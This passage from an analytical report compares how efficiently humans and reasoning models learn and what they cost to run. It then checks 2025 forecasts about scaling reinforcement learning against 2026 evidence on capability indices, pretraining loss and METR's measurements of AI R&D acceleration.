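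Scarcity could keep prices high even as chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold per year, while demand for tokens grows about tenfold. The demand figure is uncertain because it mixes large and small models. If it is roughly right, users of the largest models may get little of the savings from better hardware until supply catches up.

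## Does human learning show that a much cheaper method exists?

A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, with a brain that runs on about 20 watts. Some critics of reinforcement learning take abilities like this as proof that a far more efficient way to learn exists. They attribute reasoning models' heavy use of compute to a poor training method rather than to the difficulty of the tasks.

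### The case for a defect

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, gives the example of an entrepreneur who starts a second company. She learned a lot from running the first one, mostly from what she noticed and thought about along the way, and very little from whether it succeeded or failed. A model trained with right-or-wrong rewards learns only from the final result.

In Patel's interview *AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called this "sucking supervision through a straw". Karpathy argued that people would never make hundreds of attempts at one problem, and that after solving it they review which parts went well. He added that a book prompts people to think the material through, while a model reading it only predicts the next token. Developers can't fix this just by training a model on its own reflections, because ten reflections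 on the same chapter come out nearly identical, and training on too many of them makes the model worse.

Karpathy called reinforcement learning "terrible" but considered everything before it much worse, and he expected several major improvements in the algorithms. In his December 2025 review of the year, he credited RLVR with most of the year's progress and wrote that it had delivered a lot of capability per dollar.

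In Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a deeper problem, which is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared models to a student of competitive programming who practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student does well after only 100 hours and will probably have the better career. Sutskever expects critic models to make reinforcement learning more efficient. But training could get the same results without them, only more slowly, so they wouldn't fix poor generalization.

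Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. Even after pretraining, models need more instruction than people do to learn a new skill. Developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and grading rules for each one, but an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language.

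R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts show a similar contrast. At the 12 minutes per problem that the AIME allows, a person would need 121 years without a break to make that many, and could make only 50,000 in ten thousand hours of practice.

### A lifetime, a training run and a single problem

Many comparisons of human and model learning compare one skill an adult picks up with everything a model learns. It is fairer to compare a whole upbringing with a whole training run, or an adult learning one task with a model learning one task.

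This requires an estimate of how much the brain computes, and published estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed them for the foundation Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Estimates based on the brain's known mechanisms ranged from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPs per second. Carlsmith thought 10^15 was more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21.

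The table compares a person with R1-Zero, including its pretraining, and with the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier chip example. It uses assumed power draws of 1 kilowatt per GPU for training and 1.5 kilowatts for the newer B200, including servers and cooling.

| | Language | Energy | Compute in FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, first 20 years | 200 million tokens | 3.5 MWh | 6 × 10^21 to 6 × 10^25 |
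| R1-Zero, whole training | 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,800 MWh | about 3 × 10^24 |
| Person, one AIME problem | – | 4 Wh | 7 × 10^15 to 7 × 10^19 |
| Model, one answer of 10,000 tokens | – | 0.4 Wh | 2 × 10^15 |

The model read about 74,000 times as many tokens as a person does and used about 800 times as much energy. But if the brain performs 10^15 FLOPs per second, the model used only about five times as much compute. The brain would then do roughly 15,000 times as much computation per token of language as the model, although much of that goes to seeing, moving and other activities. People clearly learn from much less data, but they may not be efficient in their use of computation.

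Part of the energy gap may also come from the brain's hardware. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOPs per second, it gets about 17 times as much computation from each joule as a B200 running at full speed, but only about a sixth as much if it performs 10^13.

On a single problem, the model may use less energy than the person. But the figure of 0.4 watt-hours assumes that the chip generates 256 answers at once under ideal conditions. If the chip generated only one answer at a time, the model would use about 52 watt-hours, 13 times as much as the brain.

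A training run also teaches far more facts than an upbringing does. Sutskever notes that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but understands what they know more deeply. If the training run were equivalent to a thousand specialist educations, the model would need only about 74 times as much text as a person for each one. That comparison wouldn't answer Patel's point that developers need many experts for each additional skill.

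### What evolution and a larger brain could explain

People bring a lot of knowledge to any new task. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognize its objects, ladders and dangers. People took more than 20 minutes to finish this version, compared with under 2 minutes for the original.

Some human abilities are innate. Karpathy notes that a zebra can run minutes after birth, and calls pretraining "crappy evolution" because it also prepares a learner before trial and error begins. Patel replies that the genome is too small to store the equivalent of a trained model. Its 3 billion letters hold at most about 750 megabytes, while a frontier model takes up terabytes. Evolution more likely supplied a good learning algorithm and built-in goals, and each person still has to learn the rest.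 Evolution's counterpart in AI would then be the research that finds better training methods, not pretraining.

Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people are good at vision and movement. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, so he infers that people have a better general way of learning. The inference isn't conclusive, because mathematics also draws on older abilities such as spatial reasoning.

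People also learn from their senses. By one estimate, over 12 years a child's eyes send the brain about 15 times as much information as there is in 40 trillion tokens of text. But people born blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so most of this input can't be essential.

Another possible explanation is size. The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. Larger models learn more from each token, but the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind published in 2022, limits how much this can help:

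loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no model can remove. When a developer divides compute optimally between N and D, the parameter term is 0.82 times the data term (0.28/0.34). An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so it could reach the same loss with a data term 1.82 times as large. That would reduce the tokens it needs by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to 10 and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. The formula describes how well a model predicts text, not how well it reasons, but it makes size an unlikely explanation for a gap of 50,000 times or more.

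### What a model has to beat

Patel concedes that developers can afford "ludicrously inefficient" training because they spread its cost over billions of sessions. Training R1-Zero used about as much energy as 800 people use growing up. If the model did the work of more than 800 people, its training would have used less energy per worker than a person uses growing up.

A business mainly cares whether a model does a job for less than a person would charge. Ryan Greenblatt makes this point in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (February 2026). Suppose a model does a job for $3 that a person would do for $100, and its successor does a job for $30 that a person would do for $1,000. The cost per task has risen tenfold, but the model still costs 3% as much as a person. Greenblatt regards this as doing more work, not as inference scaling.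 If the model's cost rose from 3% to 30% of a person's, progress would depend on a kind of spending that can't grow much further before people become cheaper.

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* found moderate evidence that the hourly cost of frontier agents was increasing, but a later analysis of METR's data found no upward trend. On tasks of a length that a model completes about half the time, successful attempts cost about 3% of what a person would charge. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of tasks that models could do doubled about every three months.

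According to that analysis, Ord overstated hourly costs by dividing the budget needed for very long tasks by the length of shorter ones. But the 3% figure may be too low, because models may succeed mainly on the tasks that are cheapest for them. In the forum discussion of Greenblatt's essay, a critic added that a new model can cost more per hour than its predecessor when each runs at its most cost-effective budget, even if the new model performs better at every price.

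In July, METR (2026) compared people and agents on a harder problem. The problem was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which programmers try to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. METR used interviews and estimates of the work behind each record to put the human cost of making training 1% faster at about $2,500. It then gave agents up to $10,000 each to improve a record from March 2026. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement, and below that budget the agent achieves more for the same money.

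| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon for Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. METR's main estimate is that $10,000 of human work would have made it about 4% faster. Two older models made no improvements that held up in repeated tests. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50–60% of the newer models' gains, because the rest relied on brittle tricks.

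Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, and METR thinks many of them were wasted because of its setup. The two people METR interviewed had set 25 records between them, and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing to do so. One of them looked for anomalies in the trained model and formed a hypothesis before running a test, while GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly small changes to the same few settings. Critics draw a similar contrast about training, where people also need far fewer trials. But newer models have since replaced both agents, and the human estimate leaves out much of the research that contestants built on.

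*Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) finds that agents usually either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all. This would explain how models can cost 3% as much as people on tasks they complete and still be poor value on a problem that needs new ideas.

### What an existence proof leaves open

People acquire difficult skills from a few hundred million words, using a brain that runs on 20 watts. Sutskever calls this "a proof that it can be done", but adds that neurons may compute more than researchers think. If the brain performed 10^21 FLOPs per second, 20 years of life would take about 6 × 10^29 FLOPs. That is 6,000 times Epoch AI's 2025 lower bound for the largest training runs, so copying the brain's method on today's chips could take more compute than current training does.

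Human learning also doesn't show how closely current methods can match it. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) describes a neural network that learned Atari games from about two hours of play each and beat the human score on 15 of 26. It learned to predict what its actions would do and planned with those predictions, so it needed less play but more computation for each move. It still failed badly at some games that require long exploration, such as Private Eye, where it scored 100 points and a person scores about 70,000.

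Language models can already learn a new notation from a single example in the prompt. Patel calculated in the Karpathy interview that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, a 2024 model, stored about 0.07 bits per training token in its parameters, but 320 kilobytes per token of its context.

A model learns in detail from its context but loses what it learned when the context ends, and developers have not yet found a reliable way to make it last. Some of the remedies that critics asked for are already used in production models, including the critic model used to train GLM-5.2 and the hints Cursor inserted when training Composer 2.5.

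Models may not need to learn like people to keep improving. Shortly after the interview, Sutskever clarified that scaling current methods would continue to bring improvements, although something important would still be missing. Patel expects developers to earn a lot by training models on common office tasks. For the rest, he says they plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve the learning problem.

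A cheaper learner could still make today's approach obsolete. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that if a human-like learner is close, training on verifiable outcomes "is doomed". Until then, the high cost of training matters most for skills that customers rarely need. If the expert examples and compute to train a skill cost $10 million, that adds $10 to each job when the skill is used a million times, but $100,000 when it is used a hundred times. In the second case, a person who can learn the skill in a month would be far cheaper.

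## What did each view predict, and what has happened since?

In October 2025, Ord warned that cheap growth in reinforcement learning was nearly over. Over the next fourteen months, AI progress kept at least the faster pace it had reached in 2024, and Anthropic's models improved faster than before. This doesn't settle the dispute, because pretraining also began to improve quickly again and companies spent far more on compute.

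### The forecasts

Ord expected that one more tenfold increase in reinforcement learning (RL) compute might bring another jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, followed by "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Ord also believed that pretraining had already stalled, leaving longer thinking as the main way to turn more compute into better results. In a separate essay, Ord predicted narrower progress, with fewer abilities that developers hadn't planned.

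The opposing forecasts came mostly from Epoch AI. Denain expected better and more varied training tasks to increase the gains from scaling reinforcement learning, and the price of any given capability to keep falling quickly. Epoch AI had also forecast in 2025 that growth in reinforcement learning compute would soon slow, though better data and algorithms could keep models improving. These forecasts are harder to prove wrong than Ord's because they include no rate of progress that would count as a failure, so almost any continued progress fits them.

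Ord predicted that reinforcement learning compute could grow only for a while without much larger total budgets, and this has held up where figures exist. By early 2026, compute for reinforcement learning or for post-training as a whole had caught up with pretraining compute at xAI and Cursor, so further large increases at those companies require bigger total budgets. Ord also expected progress from compute to weaken after that point, which is harder to check.

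### How fast models improved

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon, the task length (in human working time) beyond which models usually fail, sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI also found that for three of four measures, two straight lines described progress best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

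The timing is only approximate, since the ECI speed-up appears several months before OpenAI released o1. It all happened before Ord's essay, so it can't test the forecast.

METR's study of Anthropic, for which its staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, covers the right period. It measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and outsiders can't fully check it because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

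Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own capability index was rising at a steady rate, according to the news site Decrypt. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company credited this to more compute and organizational investment.

| Measure | Change in pace | When the pace changed |
|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score, all developers | 1.9× | April 2024 |
| METR's time horizon | 1.4× | October 2024 |
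| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9× | October 2025 |
| AECI, models from all developers | 1.4× | October 2025 |
| Google DeepMind's internal index | no significant change | – |

METR's tentative guess is that AI help with research accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous thread on LessWrong, offers a different explanation. It argues that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's and that Anthropic's models showed none at the time. Each company has sped up about twofold once, so Anthropic may have scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. In that case, Anthropic's recent progress would be another example of the early gains that Ord described, which take little compute. It wouldn't show that such gains continue once reinforcement learning takes a lot of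 compute.

Part of the speed-up could also come from a bigger model. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data fit quite well with a jump at the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued only against a jump with no change in slope.

None of these explanations involves a slowdown. But Ord's essay allowed for one more jump, so one year of fast progress is weaker evidence against it than several years would be.

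### What pretraining loss doesn't capture

Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December 2026 help separate pretraining from everything that comes after it. Both companies reported pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token in a text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss means better prediction. For example, a model that gave three tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% would have a loss of 0.77 on them.

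OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using loss to set common limits on AI development. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists the figures Anthropic used to show how much loss leaves out.

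| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher on the index. o3's loss was only 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, but it scored 22 points higher. At the rate implied by GPT-4.5, the lower loss would account for less than 1 of those points. The other 21 or so must have come from later training and from the longer answers that this training made useful. The rate comes from a single pair of models, but even a rate several times higher would leave most of the gain unexplained.

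Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. This fits Ord's assumption that Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, used the same base model as 3.6. Three of the 10 points gained came before Anthropic introduced reasoning, so other post-training improvements also helped.

These comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from better answers at a given length and how much from longer ones. But they are strong evidence that reasoning models improved a great deal in 2024 and 2025, and that almost none of the improvement came from pretraining.

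### Pretraining improved again in 2026

OpenAI's loss then began to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate that it fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year afterward, about seven times as fast.

Ord was therefore largely right about OpenAI's pretraining up to late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. But pretraining was still a useful way to spend compute, which is where Ord's October forecast was most clearly wrong.

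The reason the loss fell is less clear. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research progress at once, and that spare compute then allowed several larger runs in quick succession. If so, the steep decline reflects a backlog and should slow once OpenAI has worked through it. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOPs. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI found better methods or mostly used more compute.

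Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. The test text is OpenAI's own code, and recent models have trained more heavily on code, so they might predict it better without improving as much elsewhere. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that for open models it made little difference whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture. That makes Ord's explanation less likely, but it isn't a direct test of OpenAI's models.

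Broad measures of capability show no matching break in 2026. Three METR researchers proposed a reason on December 5, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ both in how well they use additional output tokens and in how well they predict text. OpenAI's models may have improved first mainly by making better use of long answers and later mainly by predicting text better through pretraining, which could produce a fairly steady overall trend. METR presents this only as a possible explanation.

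Tillman also thinks longer reasoning probably caused the earlier speed-up. This fits Ord's expectation that inference would become the main way to turn compute into progress, though it was not the only one.

Ivanov also estimated how much progress came from outside pretraining. Using 19 open reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026, Ivanov predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points per year, compared with 13.3 points for the open frontier. About half of the open frontier's yearly gain (52%, 95% interval 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than better text prediction.

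That half includes reinforcement learning, distillation, longer answers and training aimed at the benchmarks, so it doesn't isolate the return to reinforcement learning compute. Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models.

### Why fast progress doesn't prove efficiency

Progress per year depends on how much a company gains from each increase in compute and on how quickly it adds compute. Suppose one company's method gains 10 points from each tenfold increase in compute and another's gains 20. If the first company increases its compute tenfold every year and the second about 3.2-fold, both improve by about 10 points per year. Readers couldn't tell from the annual scores alone which method was better.

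Spending did rise quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold per year, and that frontier training compute across the industry grows fivefold. Companies also had more money to sustain this growth. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's improvement partly to more compute.

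Anthropic's acceleration is harder to explain this way. If progress depended only on the logarithm of spending, and spending had grown fourfold per year before October 2025, improving 1.9 times as fast would have required spending to grow about 14-fold per year (4^1.9), far above Epoch AI's estimate. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

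Anthropic probably got more from each increase in compute than it had before. This favors the view that ordinary progress in methods can offset high compute use. But the improvement could have come from pretraining, data or reinforcement learning, and METR's public figures don't separate them. If METR is right about AI's contribution, some of the improvement also came from using more compute, because AI systems that help with research use compute.

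### Whether the gains were narrower

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, adds longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Progress on coding and similar tasks continued exponentially.

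The fast progress on checkable tasks doesn't seem to be an artifact of METR's statistics. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

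Ord predicted this pattern because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result. METR's judgment tasks show that models are weak at this kind of work today, but the models might still be improving at it quickly. People also find some of these tasks hard, and the results don't include a matching series for models trained with little reinforcement learning.

Evidence from individual training runs is mixed. Muse Spark improved smoothly on tasks outside its training set, but in experiments by Tan, Geng and colleagues, training on mathematics brought only marginal gains in programming and science. The prediction of narrower gains therefore has some support, but nobody has yet measured whether the gap between trained and untrained tasks is growing.

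### Forecasts still to be tested

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. Cotra (2026) adds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should instead continue at its new, faster rate without speeding up again.

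| Forecast | Observation that would decide it |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning keeps the poor slope of o1 and o3 (Ord), or new recipes steepen it (Denain) | A 2026 frontier model's training curve over at least two tenfold increases in compute, with answer length held fixed |
| Progress from compute weakens once reinforcement learning is expensive | Scores and total training compute for several successive models from one developer |
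| OpenAI's rapid pretraining gains come from clearing a backlog | Loss plotted against training FLOPs, continuing through 2027 |
| AI help with research keeps accelerating progress | A second speed-up at Anthropic, or a first one at Google DeepMind, without faster growth in compute |
| Gains become narrower | Several generations of models tested on the same unfamiliar tasks, to compare their progress with that on trained tasks |

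Most of these tests need figures that only the developers have. Anthropic has begun to share some in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a snapshot of how the company allocates compute. Testing Ord's forecast would require Anthropic to report reinforcement learning compute separately from pretraining compute for several consecutive models, along with the models' scores.
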